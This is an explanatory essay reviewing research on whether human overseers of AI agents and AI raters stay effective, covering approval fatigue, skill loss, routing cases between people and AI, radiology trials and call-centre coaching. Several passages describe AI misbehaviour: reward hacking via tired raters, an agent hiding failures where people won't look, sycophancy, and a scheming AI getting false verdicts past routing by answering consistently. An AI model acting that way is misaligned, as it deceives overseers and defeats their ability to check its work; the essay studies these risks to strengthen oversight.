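Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files and running commands. They sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people practise less, lose track of what the agent is doing and approve more quickly, and that developers then count the approvals as success. Their position paper reports no new experiment, so the argument is only as good as the research behind each step.

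Their most direct evidence for lost skill is an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. In software, *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than developers who had done the same tasks without it. That study is about failing to learn something new rather than losing an old skill, which is the more relevant problem for overseers who learn the job while working with the AI. Exposure is high. According to Anthropic, people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

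The second link concerns situation awareness, the human-factors term for knowing what a system is doing and what it is likely to do next. Agents make this difficult because they produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and their explanations may not match what they did. Mitchell and colleagues draw on 1995 research showing that operators who watch automation become worse at stepping in, but their evidence about AI agents comes mainly from interviews and personal accounts.

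Claude Code can ask users for permission before it acts, and they approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

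Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers were not risking their own code, and those who got through fifty requests may just have been people who click faster. Even so, about six in seven people approved a command they should have stopped.

A decline within one session looks like tiredness or habit. It can't be a loss of skill, because the testers knew as much about dangerous commands at the end as at the beginning. Mitchell and colleagues use "degrades" for all of these, but people recover from some more easily than others. A break can restore attention, and an hour with the agent's records can restore awareness of what it has done, but a lost skill probably takes much longer to rebuild. For coding agents, there is fairly good evidence of inattention but little of lasting skill loss.

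### What people who supervise coding agents report

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most with long experience, in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Mitchell and colleagues rely on these interviews for much of what they write about coding agents, and Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so the two don't count as separate confirmation.

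The developers described feeling distant from code they hadn't written. One wanted to make a very small change, such as to a font size, and spent quite a while working out how the agent's code worked. Asking the agent to fix a mistake created more reading, because it might change other things too, and the developer then had to review everything again.

They coped by taking shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan instead of its code, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed, and they trusted the agent most on subjects they knew little about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone could review.

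The shortcuts also make the developers somewhat less independent of the agents, even if their skill stays the same. An agent that has misunderstood a task can put the same misunderstanding into the plan, the code and the tests, so everything the developer looks at will be consistent. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when the answers matched. This is a weaker check than it seems, because leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

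Some of the interviews are evidence against this view. One developer read and approved every line. Others had moved their effort to an earlier stage, working out a detailed plan with the agent or splitting the job into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched the agent work, partly because they had already limited what could go wrong.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires coding skills that may fade when people use Claude too much. One person worried less about losing the skills themselves than about no longer being able to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was clever in a dangerous way, and that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

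Their colleagues disagreed. One said that AI had sped up their learning. Another was sure their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if they needed to. A third rejected the worry about getting rusty, saying it assumes that coding will someday go back to how it was. But even if engineers no longer need to write code, they could still need the same knowledge to check it.

The replies weren't anonymous, the staff were talking about their employer's product, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Anthropic also looked at staff usage records for Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages in a session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21. People were steering less, but these figures don't measure the effect on their skills.

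A year later, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading sensitive files, without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely to do this as the rest (61% versus 67%, a difference that could be due to chance). Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

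These careless approvals were somewhat more common among people who found it draining to monitor agents while doing other work. That fits Mitchell and colleagues' account, but the correlation was weak (0.24), and Wu and colleagues can't tell whether the strain leads to the careless approvals or results from them.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, two factors that might lead people both to hear of more problems and to approve more requests. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can be sensible, so these percentages don't measure mistakes.

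In another survey, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 73.7% of respondents named over-dependence on AI as a problem and 64.2% named skill degradation. The paper cautions that these answers don't establish any measurable change in ability. Respondents could overestimate or underestimate how much skill has been lost.

### How approvals could train the system

The last link is the loop outlined in the first section, in which training on approvals favours whatever gets approved most. Suppose an agent can present a plan in full detail or as a smooth summary. An alert overseer often sends the summary back because it leaves things out, and a tired one finds the detailed version a chore. These approval rates are invented:

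| Overseer | Detailed plan | Smooth summary |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90% | 70% |
| Tired | 80% | 98% |

If tired people make a quarter of the approval decisions, detailed plans win approval 87.5% of the time and summaries 77%, so training favours detailed plans. If they make three-quarters of the decisions, the figures are 82.5% and 91%, and training favours summaries. The switch happens at about 53%. Above that share, the shift towards summaries reinforces itself, because summaries give overseers less to think about and make more of them inattentive.

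Neither the developer nor the agent has to intend any of this. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a kind of reward hacking in which the human rater is the weak point. They also raise the possibility that an agent able to predict what people won't inspect could hide its failures there, though the basic loop doesn't require that ability.

The example also shows that the loop isn't inevitable. If enough overseers are alert, the same training pushes the agent towards detail. The outcome depends on how many approvals are careless and on whether developers use the approvals as they are or check some of them against the facts.

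Evidence supports parts of the loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic models, which tend to agree with the user. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs or actions drifted away from reality, yet the users rated the conversations favourably. These findings show that users can give high ratings to the wrong behaviour. But Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that follows the whole loop, from tired overseers to a new model to overseers whom that model makes less alert. Schroeder and colleagues showed that AI suggestions can distort an answer key, but they didn't train a model on the result.

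This link would be easier to test than the loss of skill over years. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on approvals from the first hour of people's shifts and another on approvals from the last hour. They could then plant the same errors in both agents' work and compare how often fresh overseers catch them in each.

### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections to their position. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that judging a page returned by a search engine is different from deciding whether to let an agent act in the middle of a long plan. They add that reports of failing attention are increasing, that a study using brain recordings found weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and that agents are improving too fast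 for people to keep up.

The reply shows that search engines are a poor comparison, but not that people fail to adapt. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports usage figures from Anthropic that suggest they may adapt. New users of Claude Code let it run without asking permission about 20% of the time, and very experienced users over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The rates can't settle whether people have adapted, because nobody knows how many of the turns needed an interruption.

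The brain recordings are weak evidence for this view, since people who do less of the writing might show less brain activity without losing any ability. The point about speed is stronger, because an overseer who has learned one agent's typical mistakes may have to start again when the next model arrives.

The second objection is that the problem lies in the tools, and that clearer explanations and fuller records will solve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and their proposed safeguards include changes to the interface as well as breaks and practice without AI. But they reply that explanations can be wrong, that people can trust them more than they should, and that using them takes the attention and knowledge that people are losing. A better interface also doesn't give tired reviewers a rest.

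The experiment by Recchia and colleagues supports this reply, because giving people a list of things to look up didn't make them more accurate. But what people see appears to matter. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. Neither comparison proves that the display made the difference, since people may reject a plan because they've changed their minds, and those who read diffs may already be more careful. Mitchell and colleagues make a good case that tools won't be enough, but we don't yet know how much of the damage better tools could prevent.

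The third objection is that alignment, meaning training that reliably makes AI systems do what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown that training can do this reliably, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. But a law requiring companies to provide overseers doesn't show that the overseers do any good.

Their better argument is that a common way of aligning models depends on human judgement. If tired people approve fluently written mistakes, training a model on their approvals can't remove the need for them to pay attention. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects ordinary human feedback to solve the problem. It is weaker against methods that rely on other signals, such as automatic tests or ratings from another AI, though someone still has to check that those signals are right.

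By Bainbridge's reasoning, partial success at alignment would make the overseer's job harder. Someone checking an AI that goes wrong once in ten thousand tasks gets almost no practice at finding errors and has little reason to expect any. But even if they catch nothing, the results can be better than with a less reliable AI and a well-practised overseer. If the AI goes wrong once in ten tasks and the overseer catches 90% of its errors, one error in a hundred tasks still gets through, a hundred times as many as with the more reliable AI. Results can therefore improve even as overseers get worse at finding errors. The worry of Mitchell and colleagues is most serious where the few errors that remain are also the most harmful.

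## The view that people and AI should judge separately

Supporters and critics of AI help mostly assume that an overseer sees the AI's suggestion while looking at a case, then makes the final decision. A third group of researchers objects to this arrangement itself, because a second judgement adds most when the person forming it hasn't seen the first. These researchers would divide the cases between people and AI, or show people the AI's evidence but not its verdict. A milder option is cognitive forcing, in which people record their own answer before they see the AI's.

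One reason for people and AI to judge separately is that people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to have a disease, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. An AI that has examined the same X-ray also reports 75%, because of the same shadow. The doctor has learned nothing new, so should stay at 75%. But if the doctor treats the AI's report as new evidence and multiplies the odds by three again, the result is 9 to 1, or 90%. That would have been correct if the AI had relied on an unrelated blood test instead.

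Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this into a formula for what an AI's advice is worth to a particular person:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Here v(H) is how much the person's own information H can improve their decisions if they use it perfectly, and v(A, H) is how much H and the AI's advice A can improve them together. Even a very accurate AI adds nothing as an adviser if the person already has all the information in its advice. People also lose some of the benefit when they combine the advice with their own information badly. If this loss is larger than v(A | H), the most the advice can add to what they already have, they do better without it.

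The result depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse and only a stronger one helps. When it is large, an assisted person is never the best decision-maker, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually decides best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. These results come from a model that assumes people always double-count the overlapping information, so they aren't evidence of how often real people do.

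### When people have the last word

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

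Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
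|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their hypothesized explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, oversight will get harder as AI improves, because more tasks will be like the hotel review task.

The type of task mattered too. When people chose between fixed options, the human-AI combination fell short of the better party by 0.27. When they created something, such as text or an image, it came out 0.19 ahead. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task probably isn't. Approving or rejecting an AI's output is a decision task, while writing a critique of it is closer to a creative one.

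Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative tasks had better results because the AI could fill in the routine parts, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each did the whole job. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI different parts of the work in advance. These came out 0.22 ahead on average, which could easily be chance. The analysis is good evidence that the usual arrangement, where both do the whole job, gives disappointing results, but it contains very little evidence about dividing the work.

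The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and finds the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, in the 171 of 1,955 results that allowed that comparison. Combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't, though the experiments also differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an AI from a different model family check more, but they acknowledge that different families may make similar errors.

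Some researchers dispute the pessimistic reading because people might learn when to trust an AI if experiments gave them the chance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only 10 in which some participants were told the correct answer after each case. When people had this feedback and the AI also explained itself, the combination outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse by 0.31.

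The 0.30 figure is uncertain, and none of the experiments varied only the feedback. But if feedback is the cause, people may need to work separately from the AI only until they have learned to work with it. This would help weather forecasters more than overseers, because people who check an AI's work on hard tasks often never find out the right answer.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues tested confidence-based routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

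Jain and colleagues then had an AI fact-checker judge each sentence. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded runs that broke the required format and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the confidence was 61%.

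The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The researchers also recruited 475 crowdworkers, who were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.) On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy by

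280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

from 87.7% to 89.3%. That is about 30 more correct sentences, or roughly one for every nine that people judged.

Routing gives each case to the judge who is more likely to be right, but no case gets a second opinion. In the same figures, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong. About 111 of these were among the 280 it was unsure of, and the other 125, more than half, were among the 1,638 that were never sent to a person. Even if people had judged all 280 perfectly, accuracy could not have risen above 93.5%.

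The method therefore depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. The confidence score in this study measures how consistently the AI gives the same verdict, so if the AI makes the same mistake in every run, its confidence is 100%. On these sentences, confidence matched accuracy fairly well, but Jain and colleagues warn that this may not be true of other AI raters. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, which can make a method look better than it is.

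Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided the second problem by choosing their thresholds with one group of people and testing them on another. In July 2024, 1,501 crowdworkers judged statements based on Wikipedia after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each was true. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When GPT-4o was confident, they would have done better to accept its answer. In September, the researchers tried several arrangements with 2,000 new participants, including routing in which people judged only the statements GPT-4o was unsure about:

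| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see GPT-4o's estimate | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.3% |
| Routing, with the estimate hidden from people | 74.7% |
| Routing, with the estimate shown to people | 74.9% |

Routing beat GPT-4o alone when tested with new participants, so the gain was not an accident of how the researchers chose the thresholds. People also spent less time with routing and a hidden estimate, about 16 seconds per statement averaged over all statements, compared with about 45 seconds when they judged every statement with the estimate in view.

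However, hiding GPT-4o's estimate made almost no difference once GPT-4o had taken the cases it was confident about. The benefit came from dividing the cases. Showing the estimate may have done little harm because an estimate near 50% doesn't push people in either direction.

People did badly on the confident cases because they gave too much weight to their own impressions, though they weighted GPT-4o's estimates roughly correctly. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it as certainly true than when its estimate was 50%, but Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this reduced accuracy only slightly.

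### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Someone still has to judge the cases the AI is unsure about. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether the AI could help people with these, even though it did worse on them than people did. They divided crowdworkers into ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw something different:

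- Search results alone (one group)
- Search results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence (one group)
- Different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, with the reasoning always accompanied by the evidence (six groups)
- A one-round debate, with one complete AI output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not (one group)

Three of the groups show the main pattern. The figures are for individual people on the 280 uncertain sentences:

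| What people saw | All sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the share of sentences the AI got right.)

Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped people most when the AI was right and misled them most when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. People over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with its reasoning, its confidence, or both. Those who saw only the verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, also did somewhat worse when the AI was wrong, but these drops could be due to chance.

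Everyone who saw AI output had read a warning that it could be misleading. In another test, the researchers offered people an extra hour's pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Those who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on the AI.

Neither search results alone nor the debate made a clear difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. People may have ignored them. The debate was twice as long as the next longest form of help, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate.

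Evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that raised overall accuracy by more than chance would easily explain. This result is less solid than it looks because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would look this good. The evidence for over-reliance in the two groups that saw both the reasoning and the verdict is much stronger.

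Hiding the verdict also doesn't make people fully independent of the AI, because it still selects the pages and quotations they read. If its search misses the page that disproves a claim, people who stick to its evidence will miss it too. In this experiment, seeing the evidence did no harm on the sentences the AI got wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may often have found good evidence and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

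To test what evidence would add to routing, the researchers ran another round with 264 people, this time with enough ratings per sentence to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing with these verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% in the first round. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

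A later wave of experiments suggests that practice mattered a lot. Unaided crowdworkers were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, though some of the rise may reflect who chose to come back. Routing with these unaided people gave 90.3% accuracy, and showing them the evidence barely changed that, at 90.5%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced people's individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

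Routing therefore continued to help people as they improved, while evidence stopped helping. Jain and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help is a "moving target". A developer who tested an assistant on beginners and kept using it for a year might not notice that it had stopped helping, or had started to do harm.

It is unclear how far these results apply to professional overseers. The crowdworkers had passed a general competence check but weren't selected for their ability to check facts, and a skilled reviewer might not benefit from the evidence even on the first day. Single sentences are also unusually easy to check, because a web search is often enough. A long plan or a large change to a program is harder to split into separate claims, and it can be a mistake as a whole even if every statement in it is true.

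The study also relied on an answer key, which is how the researchers knew that people did better than the AI on those 280 sentences. On tasks too hard for trained people to label, a developer can't check where people still do better, and would have to trust the AI's confidence without knowing whether it is justified.

### Dividing patients between doctors and AI

Radiologists have much more training than crowdworkers and more at stake, but they also find it hard to combine an AI's judgement with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. They read them with an AI's estimates of how likely various conditions were, with the patient's clinical history, with both or with neither. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the pooled opinions of five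 experienced specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's estimates were highly confident and got worse when its estimates were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did help. So the radiologists could contribute information the AI lacked, but they were poor at combining it with the AI's estimates.

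Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated those estimates as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. In the researchers' model, double counting the shared evidence can make a doctor's judgments worse, but giving the AI too little weight can't do so by itself, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. The best arrangement they found assigned most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help.

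This conclusion depends on the doctors continuing to make the same mistakes. If they combined the information correctly, many more patients would be best off with an AI-assisted radiologist, so better training could change the answer. The crowdworkers who judged Wikipedia statements were overconfident in their own impressions, while the radiologists' main errors concerned the AI's estimates, so the same training is unlikely to fix both.

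In an editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol argue for dividing the work between AI and radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three arrangements they propose. In the first, the AI prepares the patient's background before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan and the AI then drafts the report. In the third, which resembles confidence-based routing, the AI clears normal scans, radiologists handle others, and some cases go to both. Rajpurkar and Topol don't favour full automation, and they call for pilot programmes to test their proposals in real clinics.

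A large trial has tested a cautious version of case allocation. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. ecancer describes how the MASAI trial, at four sites in Sweden, used AI to sort mammograms by risk and send low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. HealthDay (2026) reports results for 105,934 women. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group with ordinary double reading. The researchers concluded that screening with AI was no worse than double reading.

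MASAI supports letting an AI decide how much human attention a case receives, but it did not keep the human and AI judgements separate. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so they saw its suggestions while reading the scans. A person still looked at every mammogram, whereas the routing in the DeepMind study used the AI's verdict alone for 85% of the sentences.

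### Cases where the AI is better

The more radical conclusion is that people should stop checking cases that the AI judges better than they do. On the 1,638 sentences where the DeepMind fact-checker was confident, it was right about 92% of the time. A majority vote of crowdworkers was right about 82% of the time, or 87% if the appendix has the correct figure. Letting the crowdworkers overrule the AI would have cost more and made the final verdicts less accurate.

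Improvements in AI strengthen this argument. In the August 2026 version of their fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements best sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from sending them, in percentage points | 2.3 | 0.4 |

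People would add one correct verdict for every 20 statements they judged with GPT-4o, and one for about every 35 with Sol. If people instead made every decision while seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, which is lower than Sol's own.

These are predictions, because the researchers ran no new experiment with people. They assumed that someone who sees "70% likely to be true" reacts the same way whichever AI it comes from. The answer key may also be too unreliable to measure a difference of 0.4 points. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol and the key disagreed, and found the key wrong or ambiguous on 12.

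Jain and colleagues still want to keep people involved, for three main reasons. People may keep some knowledge and skills that AI lacks, and a model that has learned to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses may not fool a person with different weaknesses. Information about what people want also has to come from people, particularly as their values change. Finally, a more capable AI might secretly pursue its own aims, known as scheming, and sabotage the ratings. Jain and colleagues accept that people might stop rating outputs themselves and instead write the rules for AI raters or test whether those raters are any good.

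The point about values is a good reason to ask people what they want, but not to have them check whether a sentence about algae is true. Scheming is a better reason to keep people on routine checks, but it also counts against confidence-based routing, because the AI's own outputs determine its confidence and therefore what people see. A scheming AI could get a false statement past its overseers just by giving the same verdict every time.

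The argument for removing people also has a gap, because someone less accurate than the AI can still help flag its mistakes. If people were right on 82% of the 1,638 confident sentences, and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would disagree with the AI on about 372 sentences, including about 103 of its 125 mistakes. Overruling the AI each time would correct about 103 verdicts but make about 269 correct ones wrong. Sending the 372 sentences to a trained fact-checker instead would let someone who could recognise the AI's confident mistakes review most of them.

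This would take a lot of human work, since people would have to judge every sentence again, though a random sample would be enough to show how often the AI is confidently wrong. The assumption that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's is also too generous. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided people were right 71.3% of the time where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong, so the two tended to have trouble with the same sentences. The alarm would work even less well if people saw the AI's answer first. People who saw its reasoning and verdict were right on only about 45% of the sentences it had got wrong.

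## What call-centre workers learned from real-time AI suggestions

Most of the experiments described so far followed people for a few hours or weeks, which is too short to show whether coaching builds skill or erodes it. Customer support data cover a longer period. Some companies have given their support workers an AI tool that reads their chats with customers and suggests replies. Company records show how the same workers performed before they had the tool, while they used it, and when it broke down.

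For *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the researchers analysed 3 million chats by 5,172 support workers at a large company that sells business software. Workers with the tool solved 15% more customer problems per hour. (The first version of the paper, from April 2023, put the gain at 14%.)

### A tool trained on the best workers

The customers were small businesses in the United States, and most of the workers were in the Philippines. Many questions were about payroll, taxes or access to accounts. A chat took about 40 minutes on average, mostly spent finding out what was wrong. The best workers tended to ask more questions before proposing a solution, so they wasted less time solving the wrong problem.

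The tool's developer started with the language model GPT-3 and trained it further on past chats, labelled with results such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. It gave more weight to chats by top performers. Further training favoured replies that were empathetic and professional and that pointed to the right documentation. The tool suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only the worker could see these suggestions and decide whether to send, edit or ignore them. The tool suggested nothing on topics where it had too little training data.

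This coaching therefore passed on the habits of the company's best workers, but an AI that coaches overseers may have no such experts to learn from.

The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Workers first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people taught these sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. The average share of a team with the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021.

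The staggered start made a comparison possible. If someone received the tool in November, the researchers could compare the change in that person's results with the change over the same months among workers who didn't have it. Their model was, in words:

problems solved per hour = the worker's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × tool + chance

Here "tool" is 1 in months when the worker had the tool and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of having it. The estimate is right only if workers with and without the tool would otherwise have changed in the same way. Managers decided who started when, and the workers they chose were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got the tool. The model accounts for a constant gap like this one, but not for managers picking people who were about to improve anyway.

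Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by using the date when a worker's team first got the tool instead of the worker's own date. The estimated gain became larger. They also looked at a pilot in which the company had randomly chosen about half of some 50 workers to get the tool. The results were similar, but the researchers couldn't identify the pilot's control group from the records, so they compared the chosen workers with everyone else who lacked the tool.

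### Faster work, and better work from beginners

The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 0.30, from a base of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled 0.37 more of them per hour, partly by doing several at once. On average, the share of problems they solved (82%) and customer satisfaction barely changed. At that success rate, 0.37 extra chats would produce about 0.30 extra solutions, so the additional chats account for roughly the whole gain.

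Beginners and weaker workers improved in both speed and quality. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, and their success rates and customer satisfaction also rose. New workers without the tool took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 solved problems an hour, while those who had it from the start took two months. In an earlier draft, the researchers avoided calling this a "learning curve" because they couldn't tell from speed alone whether people had learned anything or were just following suggestions.

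The most skilled fifth of workers solved no more problems per hour than before, and their success rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the AI's suggestions may have distracted these workers or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Either would be a concern for oversight, where a company would want its best people to handle the hardest cases.

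The benefit also depended on the topic. The tool shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. After the researchers adjusted for how common a topic was overall, the tool helped workers most with the topics they had personally seen least. It makes sense to want help with unfamiliar topics, but workers are also least able to tell when a suggestion about them is wrong.

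### Following more of the advice

Workers followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and half of the workers followed between 23% and 50%. Those who followed the fewest in their first month still became 10% more productive, and those who followed the most gained close to 25%. Following more suggestions may have caused the larger gain, but some people may have followed more because the suggestions suited them, or because they were better workers in other ways.

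In the first month, the third of workers who followed the AI's advice least took up fewer than 20% of its suggestions, but by the fifth month their rate had risen by more than half. Workers with over a year's experience initially followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months' experience, but the gap had closed after five months.

The most skilled workers increased their use of the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though they gained little speed and lost some quality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say some of them may have relied on the tool too much. The figures can't establish over-reliance in the strict sense, because nobody recorded which suggestions were wrong.

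The developer counted a suggestion as followed if the worker pasted it in or typed something very similar. A worker who had learned the tool's style and wrote the same reply unprompted would also be counted. A rise in the rate at which workers followed suggestions therefore does not prove that they were becoming less careful.

### When the suggestions stopped

Brynjolfsson and colleagues knew that faster work could hide a decline in what support workers could do without the tool. They mention research that found people who follow GPS directions learn less about an area than people who use a map. To check for such a decline, they looked at how the workers did when the tool had failed.

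These outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and didn't always affect everyone. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system by running a load test. On a normal day, 30–40% of chats had no suggestions, but that morning the figure rose to almost 100%.

Compared with before workers had the tool, chats were 10–15% shorter while it was working and 15–25% shorter during outages. Workers were not much faster than they had been originally if an outage came one month after they got the tool, but they were clearly faster if it came after three months. Those who had followed the advice closely in their first month kept their speed when the tool failed, while those who had often ignored it were no faster than before they had it.

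This is some of the best evidence that coaching can teach people lasting skills. If the workers had only been copying replies, they should have slowed down when the replies stopped. The researchers think that workers learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. Previously, managers had coached them by reviewing only a few chats once a week, and had often just told them to work faster.

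The estimates have several weaknesses. Outages were rare, so the figures are imprecise. People also seemed to save more time without the tool than with it, which is odd. The researchers say in the earlier draft that outages were "not necessarily random", and in both versions that workers may have received different kinds of chats at those times. If outage chats were simply easier, though, the workers who had ignored the advice should have got through them faster too, and they didn't. Workers also chose how much advice to follow, so the two groups may have differed in how quickly they learned from anything.

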